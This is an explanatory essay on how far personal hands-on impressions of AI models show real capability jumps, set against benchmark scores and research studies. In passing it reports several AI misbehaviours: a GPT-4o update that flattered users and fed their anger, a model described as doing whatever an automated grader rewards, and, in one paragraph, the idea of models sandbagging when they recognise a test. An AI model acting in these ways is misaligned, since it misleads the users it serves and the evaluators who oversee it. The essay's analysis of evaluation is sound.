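# How reliable are personal hands-on impressions as evidence of jumps in AI capability?

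## What hands-on impressions are and what they can be checked against

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new AI models every few months, and people judge each one mainly by looking up its scores on standard tests or by using it for a while and forming their own opinion. These two methods can lead to different conclusions. On 17 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which gave its results for OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model came second on the firm's main index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above the previous Astra. Ten days later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that the model was highly intelligent but complained that it was bad at working out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz also reported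 that most users' feedback was negative.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not really dispute this. In a launch message quoted by Mowshowitz, he called the new models very smart and said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". The high score and the negative reception may both have been accurate, because they concerned different qualities of the models.

A hands-on impression is a judgement of a model that someone forms by using it on their own tasks, without fixed scoring. Many users call this a vibe test. It is harder to tell whether such judgements are good evidence of capability, which is what a model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. A capability jump is an increase in capability much larger than the usual step from one release to the next. Many people say they have felt a jump, or that a much-advertised one never came.

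### How people vibe-test

Vibe-testing is common, but researchers had paid little attention to it as a practice until *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, April 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and collected public examples. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model. When asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its reported scores suggested, 86% of those who answered said yes.

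That second figure includes anyone who had ever noticed such a mismatch, even once, and the survey could not establish whether the score or the impression was wrong. The same people rated how closely their impressions generally matched published results, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely). Half chose 5 or 6, and nobody chose 1 or 7. So the typical respondent thought the two matched fairly well, with some memorable exceptions.

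The respondents' methods matter more for detecting jumps. About 74% tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared the outputs of different models. Only 39% re-ran the same prompt to see whether the answer held up, although a model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. About half improvised their tests for each new model, and 10% kept a consistent set. Someone who improvises has no baseline, because they are comparing the new model's answer to one question with their memory of an older model's answer to another.

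When judging the answers, 92% of respondents looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at fit with their own workflow. Respondents most often said that benchmarks miss workflow fit, followed by style and tone.

Itzhak and colleagues recruited a small sample through social media posts aimed at technical people. Of the respondents, 47% called themselves AI or machine-learning experts and 92% used AI tools every day. If anything, these people should be better than average at testing models, which makes their loose habits more significant. The survey gives little idea of how casual users test models.

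For the second part of the study, the researchers gathered 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. Each had to name a specific model, describe at least one concrete test and include a qualitative judgement. Language models extracted and labelled the tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers chose the comparisons for variety, so the sample shows what kinds of vibe test exist but not how common each kind is.

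Itzhak and colleagues concluded from the survey and the collection that users personalise both what they test and how they judge the result. Users' tests vary in the type of task, its difficulty, how much is left unsaid, and whether they supply documents or code to work from. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asks two models for an explanation in terms of cooking, aimed at people with no technical background, and prefers the answer that seems more intuitive. A programmer could run the same prompt and prefer the other answer because it is shorter. In a coding experiment in the same paper, tailoring both the test and the judging criteria to a particular user could reverse which model came out ahead.

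The study lists eleven things people attend to when they judge output. One is correctness, but most of the others, such as clarity, tone, mental effort, friction and seeming human, are not strictly capabilities.

### Four things an impression can be about

People rarely specify what they mean when they say a model is better. It helps to separate four possibilities.

Sometimes the impression is about the model's capability, as when a developer gives a new model a bug that the old one could not fix, and it fixes the bug. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era*, a comparison of two coding models, reports one such impression, that OpenAI's model seemed slightly better at finding and fixing bugs. The writer admits that much of this view came from reading other people's reports, and that the advantage was minor in personal use. Many other opinions that are taken as first-hand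 probably also come largely from other people's reports.

An impression can also be about how a model answers, including the length, tone, formatting and amount of jargon. The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (August 2026) collected complaints from Reddit users that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had become wordier and harder to read. The AI Downside is an anonymous blog that is hostile to AI and picks its examples accordingly, but even it conceded that raw capability might have improved over the same period.

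Impressions also depend on the product around the model. Most people use a model through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming. The user or the company also chooses a reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but at a lower one it tied with its rivals at 62. Two people may therefore disagree about Fable because they used different settings.

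Usage limits are also part of the product. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) mentions a paying ChatGPT user who was using up a five-hour Codex allowance in less than an hour. The blog post *GPT-5.6’s Benchmarks Are Great* describes a customer who left Anthropic over its quota rules but did not think its model had got worse. Companies also use limits in their advertising. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised that the new models would use fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), so customers could get more done within their limits.

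Finally, an impression can be about usefulness to one person. In *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, Caswell (2026) used the model to build a website for organising family life and was pleased with it. This is good evidence that Astra was useful to Caswell, but very weak evidence that it was more capable than the model before it, because the older model might also have succeeded.

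Real reviews often mix judgements of capability, usefulness, manner and product. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, an enthusiastic account of the earlier Astra, called it smarter and more reliable than Anthropic's Fable 5 "for my work", praised its plain English and recommended medium reasoning effort for everyday use. A benchmark can directly check only the claims about capability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day as the review, 3 September, scored the two models as equal on a coding index. Shumer's review covered more than coding, and the preference may have been sound for Shumer's purposes, but "smarter" is a claim about the model, and the coding scores don't support it.

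### Benchmarks, post-training and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on different models. The tasks can be exam-style questions or practical work. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. One has 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions, another has 70 scientific research tasks that the model carries out on a computer, and a third grades code changes by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the total.

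An average like this can rise while some part of it stays flat or falls. GPT-6.2 Astra gained its five points on the main index without improving on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the main index and lost three on the coding one, mostly because its answers on one test left out key facts more often than its predecessor's had. A programmer who complained in November that Sol had got worse and a scientist who found it improved could both have been right about their own fields.

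A language model first learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it follows instructions and answers. By changing post-training, a company can make a model terser, friendlier or more obedient without adding much to what it knows. It can also use post-training to teach the model new skills. Users see only the answers, so they cannot easily tell whether a model has become more capable or only answers differently.

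Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in ordinary use or a basic test and its performance after careful elicitation. When that gap is large, casual users' impressions and benchmark scores can both understate the model's ability.

### Two ways to get it wrong

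An impression can fail as evidence of a capability jump in two ways. One is over-detection, which means reporting a change in capability that did not happen or overstating one that did, whether the change is a gain or a decline. An obvious cause is confusing the four objects above. For example, a user may correctly notice that answers have become shorter and wrongly infer from this that the model has become stupid.

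Under-detection means missing or understating a real change in capability. The most likely cause is that the user's tasks were too easy. For someone who wants help with emails, the model from two releases ago may already have been good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra did especially well on physics reasoning and scientific research tasks, but ordinary emails wouldn't show that. A user could correctly notice that their emails were no better than with the last model and wrongly conclude that the new model was no more capable.

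Running the same old prompts several times on both models, with the same settings, helps users avoid seeing a jump that didn't happen. It does little to help them notice a real jump they would otherwise miss. For that, they need harder and more varied tasks, ideally ones that the previous model failed.

### Why no yardstick settles the matter

To call an impression mistaken, one needs something better to compare it with. Benchmarks are the natural candidate, and they have well-known faults.

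The first is leakage. Models train on text from the internet, so if a test's questions and answers are public, a model may have seen them already and its score may partly reflect memory. Companies can also tune a model to a popular test. Optimized by Otto's *Do AI models still keep getting better, or have they plateaued?* is a blog post by a user who trusts first-hand experience more than benchmarks. It cites reports that Meta entered a specially chat-tuned model on the ranking site LM Arena instead of the actual Llama 4. Judges on that site compare answers without knowing which model produced them, but this does not help if the model being tested differs from the one people will use. The blogger responded by writing a small private test that no model could have seen in training. Professional testers have made a similar change, and 60% of the Artificial Analysis index now rests on private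 questions or withheld answers.

Benchmarks also saturate. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can no longer separate them or show real improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index in September 2026 for this reason. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists that test as a "legacy" evaluation, along with AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index in early September and 57 on the harder version in late October, which a reader who missed the change of version might have taken for a decline.

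Good measures of AI capability can disagree even when nobody has cheated. Artificial Analysis's first results put GPT-6 Astra level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used another combined measure, from the research group Epoch AI, which put Astra first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On Epoch's software engineering measure, Fable led by 167 to 164. Whether Astra was an advance on Sol thus depended on the index, and a user who felt no difference between them could have cited a reputable one in support.

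A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, especially on an evaluation. If it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes when it is probably being tested, it could sandbag selectively, so that testers see a different level of performance from other users.

The best check on an early impression is often a later and broader evaluation, because testers have had time to write tasks the model has not seen, cover more kinds of work and examine the results by field. One such evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), appeared within days and used a new benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its overall rank fits its high score on the Artificial Analysis index, while its software engineering result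 lends some support to any programmers among the disappointed users.

One of the eleven fields is alignment, roughly whether a model does what people intend. Astra scored 37.6% on it, four times the previous best. In their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, Kan and colleagues attributed much of the gain to tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. But Mowshowitz had found the model "pretty misaligned" in use, prone to doing whatever an automated grader would reward, and took the result as a reason to doubt the metric.

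## The case for trusting direct experience over benchmark scores

Mowshowitz used a model, disliked it and then doubted the benchmark. Several well-known writers on AI similarly think that when a score and long personal use disagree, people should usually believe the use. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of an "evaluation crisis", and at the end of that year he admitted in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* to a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes asking trusted people outside the AI companies how they judged a model. They were generally "going on vibes" and collecting impressions from others who did the same.

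Ethan Mollick, a business professor, holds a milder version of the view. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2025, he accepts that benchmarks taken together track some real underlying ability. But he thinks they do little to help people choose a model for a particular job, and he recommends interviewing a model much as one would interview a job candidate.

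Luu also makes an exception for very large differences in capability. Otherwise, he thinks simple claims that one model is better than another are generally wrong. A capability jump is a large difference by definition, so his case against benchmarks is weaker for jumps. Much of that case concerns models of similar ability. On DeepSWE, for example, a coding benchmark of about 100 tasks, the best models pass most of the easy tasks every time and fail most of the hard ones every time. The few tasks in between decide the ranking, and Luu points out that swapping a handful of them could reverse it.

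### Training for the test

Karpathy argues that tasks suited to benchmarks are also suited to training, because a program can check the answers. During training, the model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Companies don't have to train on the benchmark's actual questions. According to Karpathy, teams build similar practice problems, and the model becomes very good in that small area without necessarily improving much around it.

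In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that a big AI company would release a model without some set of tests on which it beats its competitors. If he is right, customers can learn very little from good launch-day scores, because every new model has them.

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement. Contamination can inflate scores, but scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explained that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so the test may reject other solutions that work.

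People who test a model on their own unpublished work avoid the risk that it saw the test in training. Professional testers also use private questions, so this isn't a reason to prefer impressions to scores. A personal test can also lose this protection if it becomes well known. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and by now any company could train a model for that test.

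Companies can train for impressions too. In a 2025 essay that Willison quoted, Thane Ruthenis argued that a better personality easily makes a model feel smarter. Ruthenis at first found the summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, dense and intelligent, but later decided that most of them were ordinary AI slop underneath. Meta entered a chat-tuned version of Llama 4 on a ranking site, which suggests that companies know how much a model's manner affects people's judgments of it.

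### How long is long enough?

Some faults show up only over weeks of work. Luu noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The few people he asked had noticed the same with these or similar models, including some who preferred Claude and mainly used it. Yet two benchmarks on detecting false information or making things up gave the opposite result, and in one, Opus 4.8 detected the false information 95% of the time.

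Luu had a similar experience with board games. In a small test, he used a single prompt to ask each model for a program that could play the card game Lost Cities, and Opus did substantially better than GPT. But when he supervised a longer effort to build a very strong game-playing program, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept inventing explanations and going off course.

Luu doesn't claim to know why the results conflict. He suspects that the benchmarks measure a different kind of invention from what comes up in debugging, but he acknowledges that he and his acquaintances may have been unlucky or used Opus badly. The agreement of people who like Claude is some evidence, since they would be biased in its favor. But the group is small, and Luu may have prompted the answer by asking.

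Supporters also value direct experience for its speed, but if its value comes from long use, early impressions should be worth less. In February 2025, Karpathy tried xAI's Grok 3 for about two hours and, in a verdict Willison reproduced, placed it around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Grok 3 also led a ranking based on users' votes at the time, which gave his quick impression some support.

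Other early verdicts did not last. Goedecke recalls that the mood around GPT-5 was very negative at launch. Three months later he considered it a very strong model for work in which the AI uses tools over many steps, and his favourite for such work was a coding version, GPT-5-Codex. That version, rather than slow discovery of what GPT-5 could already do, may explain part of his change of mind. Still, his explanation for the delay is plausible. Users have to work on a hard problem themselves to tell whether a model has solved it well, and few will spend that time on a model that may be poor.

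Willison gives an unusually clear example in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (November 2025). He had early access to Opus 4.5 and spent a weekend using it on one of his software projects. It did most of the work on changes to 39 files. His access ran out on Sunday evening with some of the work unfinished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

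Willison thought his tasks had failed to bring out any difference between the models, and that ordinary programming was a worse test than he had expected. He did not conclude that the models were equally capable. He later described November 2025 as feeling like an inflection point for coding agents, and named Opus 4.5 as one of the models responsible. If the later judgement is right, a very experienced user spent a whole weekend doing real work with a model that was part of a jump and did not notice the jump.

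The speed advantage is also smaller than it sounds, because companies and testing firms often publish scores on the day of release. Users are ahead mainly of new and broader evaluations, which may take days or months. Quick tests can produce impressive results that aren't informative. In August 2026 Karpathy had Claude Opus 5, his own employer's model, turn a paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* into an animated 3D scene. It took the model about two hours and 5,500 lines of code. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, he regarded the result as more of a vibe check than a hard benchmark.

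Karpathy has described another limit on first-hand evidence. In April 2026, he complained that many people base their opinion of AI on the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Their direct experience is of an outdated model, so it tells them little about the latest ones.

### Qualities that nobody scores

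Mollick observes that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding. They offer little help to someone who wants to compare models on writing, business advice or empathy. To show what goes unmeasured, he invented GuacaDrone, a dubious company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked several models ten times each to rate its prospects from 1 to 10.

Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Mollick would have given it 2 or less. Standard tests would not reveal this difference between models, which should matter to a business that asks a model for advice every day. But Mollick found it by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the scores, which is closer to a small benchmark than to a vibe test. He says himself that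 organisations can't rely on vibes to find such patterns.

Itzhak and colleagues tried to measure how much personal needs affect comparisons between models. They took 100 short programming problems from each of two standard benchmarks and invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have put it. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten versions to pairs of models in which one was expected to be more capable.

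An answer won if it was correct and the other was not. Otherwise, judges compared the two on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's work, giving more weight to what that user cared about. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first model in each pair won on one of the two benchmarks.

| Models compared | Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
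| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| | Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| | Personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | Original | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Personalised | 93% | 90% | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | Original | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| | Personalised | 54% | 67% | 62% | 54% |

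On the original prompts, the beginner almost always preferred GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to the much stronger GPT-5.1. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's answers tended to be brief, while the small model explained things like a tutor. Once the prompt showed that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time. Neutral rewordings left the results roughly unchanged, so rewording alone doesn't explain the shift.

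Personalised prompts mostly moved preferences towards the model that the researchers expected to be more capable. A beginner who copied a terse test question from the internet might have decided that GPT-5.1 was worse than a far smaller model, and might have avoided that mistake by asking in their own words. There were exceptions, such as the advanced developer, whose preference for GPT-5.1 over the small model fell from 91% to 58%.

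The judges in this experiment were language models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, which were also among the models being compared. Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students check 32 comparisons. The students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight of the comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low and the result inconclusive. The shifts may therefore partly reflect the judges' own biases. They are decent evidence that the choice of prompt can reverse a comparison, but much weaker evidence of what real beginners would prefer.

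### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Supporters of direct experience often cite a case where a company had both kinds of evidence and followed the wrong one. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes to post-training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, in check. The sycophancy included endorsing users' doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive acts.

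Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly identified sycophancy.

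OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective warnings alone. It went ahead, mainly because users in the A/B test had reacted positively, and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The company concluded that its decision was wrong and that its testers had noticed a problem its other measures missed. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block future launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks.

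That reading is fair, but the A/B test also recorded direct experience. Ordinary users had tried the model and liked it, and their approval helped lead to its release. The episode therefore supports trusting experienced testers over a quick poll of users, but it gives much less support to trusting hands-on impressions in general. It also concerned the model's manner rather than its capability.

Better tests might also have caught the problem. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the LessWrong post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* argues that they should have. But someone has to think of a test before anyone can run it, and experienced testers can help by noticing that something is odd before they know what to measure. It is hard to know when to act on such a feeling, though. Interconnects, discussing the same episode, remarked that testers can talk themselves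 into thinking a model is good or bad, and that relying on their judgement feels risky.

### Code that passes and code that people would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides better evidence that expert users see things a score doesn't capture. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know whether solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would satisfy the people who maintain the software.

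METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all of these patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted.

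The maintainers approved only 68% of those human patches. Reviewers evidently differ or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the automatic scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

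Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or failed to solve the original problem. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

This is strong evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how useful the code is. It bears less directly on jumps in capability, because a score that is always too high by the same amount would still measure improvement correctly. METR did find that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. But it considers this result weak, and the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available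 at release.

From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches in the sample that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63. According to METR, the improvement was mostly in code quality. A maintainer who said that Sonnet 4.5 was clearly better would have been reporting a real improvement that the benchmark barely measured. But these maintainers worked blind, reviewed many patches and recorded their reasons. People who post their opinion of a model on the day it comes out rarely do any of that.

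### The trouble with remembered successes

The main objection to trusting experience is that people remember an unrepresentative selection of it. A user who watches a new model fix a bug that had defeated the old one will remember it and probably tell others, but may forget a dozen tasks on which the models did equally well. The user may also never check whether the old model would have fixed the bug on another try. Luu, who distrusts benchmarks himself, repeats a comparison with gamblers, who often become superstitious because their results vary so much. He thinks choosing a model because it once produced a good answer is not very different from wearing lucky socks.

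The objection also applies to the GPT-4o story. OpenAI described one update that its testers were uneasy about, and they turned out to be right. It did not say how many updates had felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble.

Supporters of direct experience reply that users can choose their tasks before the new model arrives. Willison advises people to write down every task that a model fails and try it on later models, a tip he credits to Mollick. The programmer ezyang (2025), in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, recommends building a test set from problems one has already put to a model, which he says takes little extra effort. Carlini had done much the same in *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), using questions he cared about and avoiding elaborate prompts because he doesn't use them in real life. In 2026 Willison released smevals, a tool for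 running and grading small sets of such tests.

A list made in advance prevents people from remembering only the successes, but it can introduce a subtler error. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 40% of the time, and a user tries such tasks once each and writes down the ones that fail. When the list reaches ten, a new model of the same ability will solve about four of them, which will look like four new skills. The remedy, again, is to run both models several times on each task.

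The reply is convincing with that precaution, although by then the user has built a small private benchmark. This benchmark keeps the best features of direct experience, since the tasks are secret and relevant and the user decides what counts as a good answer. Few people seem to do this, and even Willison admitted in November 2025 that models had solved the tasks on his list one by one and that he had not replaced them.

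## The case that personal impressions are mostly noise and expectation

Most people judge a new model on a handful of answers to whatever tasks they have that week, rather than on a private benchmark, and they know which model wrote each answer. Sceptics think this is enough to explain most hands-on impressions. Luck has a large effect when there are only a few answers, and people who know a model's name tend to see what they expect from it.

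### What ten tries can show

Suppose an old model succeeds on 60% of a user's tasks and a new one on 70%, which would cut failures by a quarter. If the user tries each model ten times and the tries are independent, the new model scores higher 59.5% of the time, the two tie 16.6% of the time, and the old model scores higher 23.9% of the time. About two users in five would therefore see no improvement or a decline. With fifty tries each, the new model would score higher about 83% of the time.

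Researchers usually want a test to meet two standards. If the models are equally good, it should report a difference no more than 5% of the time (the 5% level). If one model really is better by the expected amount, it should detect this 80% of the time (80% power). With *n* tries each, luck shifts the gap between the two measured success rates by a typical amount, the standard deviation, of

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / *n*] = √(0.45 / *n*).

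To limit false alarms to 5% and catch 80% of real differences, the true gap must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured gap (1.96 for the first standard plus 0.84 for the second). The true gap here is 0.1, so *n* must be about 0.45 × (2.8 / 0.1)², or roughly 350 tries of each model. With only ten tries of each, the standard deviation is 0.21, about twice the gap that the user is trying to see.

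Almost nobody tries two models 350 times each before posting an opinion. A user needs fewer tries if both models get the same tasks, since an unusually hard batch then lowers both models' results, but ten tries are still far too few.

A large jump is much easier to see. If the old model succeeds 5% of the time and the new one 60%, the same formula gives 0.2875 × (2.8 / 0.55)², or 7.5, so about eight tries per model are enough. The formula is rough for samples this small, and Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, would need 13 tries per model. But with eight tries each, the new model would still get the higher score more than 99% of the time.

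Luck is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that one model is slightly better than another, but a weak reason to doubt that a model now often does something its predecessor almost never could, if the user tried that kind of task several times on both.

Users can also choose their evidence after seeing it. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of completing any of a user's tasks, and the user gives each model one try at ten tasks. On any one task, there is a 25% chance that the new model succeeds and the old one fails. The chance of at least one such task in ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Nearly every user would have a true story about a task that only the new model completed, and nearly every user would also have the opposite story. Which one they tell may depend on what they already believed.

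### False alarms among a million users

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and never changes. About 3.3% of users who try ten tasks will see it succeed on five or fewer. To those users, a model that used to work well now seems to fail at least half the time.

If a million people each try ten tasks on the same day, about 33,000 of them will have this experience. If one in a hundred of those posts about it, that makes about 330 honest complaints in a day about a model that is as good as it was the day before. Someone who tries ten tasks on each of twenty working days has a 49% chance of at least one day this bad, so most regular users will eventually have one.

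These figures are for tasks that are all equally hard. In practice, someone who starts a harder project will get a run of failures, so bad days are more common than calculated.

### Generalising from a few answers

After judging a model's answers, users usually also form a view of what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Survey participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

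For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Wrong answers seemed to change minds more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict when people would revise their beliefs, and its predicted chance of revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People could also generalise too far. Some participants saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly track the positions of players in a puzzle about a soccer team. They became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

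Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than not, but worst for a cautious user who would rely on one only when 99% sure. The researchers concluded that the largest models can inspire false confidence. But the eight scores for the cautious user all lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the evidence for this is thin. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, whereas real users see many.

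*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that an error on an easy task lowers people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a hard one. Users may therefore credit a new model with abilities it lacks after it solves one difficult problem, or miss a real improvement after it makes one mistake on an easy task.

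How an answer looks also affects how people judge it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. One set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

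Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses. Training a model to give longer explanations could therefore make it seem more reliable without making it more accurate. Users who complain about wordy answers can still believe them.

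Most of these participants knew little about the subjects of the questions, and for the trivia questions they were told not to look anything up. A programmer can check a model's code much better by running it than by judging the tone of the model's explanation. The result applies mainly to users who ask about things they can't easily verify.

### Seeing what one expects

Patients sometimes feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient because they expect it to work. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for a similar effect with AI in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They told people that an AI system would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to their stress level, but no such system existed.

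In the second of two experiments, each person attempted 40 puzzles with supposed help from an AI and 40 without. The 75 people included in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles (61%) with the AI and 21.1 (53%) without it. They actually solved 61.2% and 60.8%, a difference well within chance. Trying the puzzles lowered people's opinion of their performance in both conditions, but they still thought they had done better with the AI.

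The result was weaker in the first experiment, where the webcam story had no significant effect but a simpler story, in which the system responded to mistakes, did. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that telling people a computer mouse had AI support raised their expectations but did not change their performance or how they rated the device after using it. Mouse users quickly see whether they have hit the target, so expectation may influence them less than it influences people judging a piece of writing.

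Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment much closer to a model launch. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse model from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

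Before starting the three tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model they actually used.

Morabito and colleagues also found that whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, as did growing confidence in their own ability to work with it. Performance on the tasks did not predict the change in opinion and was only loosely related to that confidence. METR's trials of developers also examine this kind of mismatch.

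These results are suggestive but have weaknesses. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who also agreed only modestly with one another. A noisy measure of quality can hide a real link between quality and opinion. It's also not very surprising that people who said a model had exceeded their expectations then had a higher opinion of it. Each participant used the model for only one session, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last over months of work.

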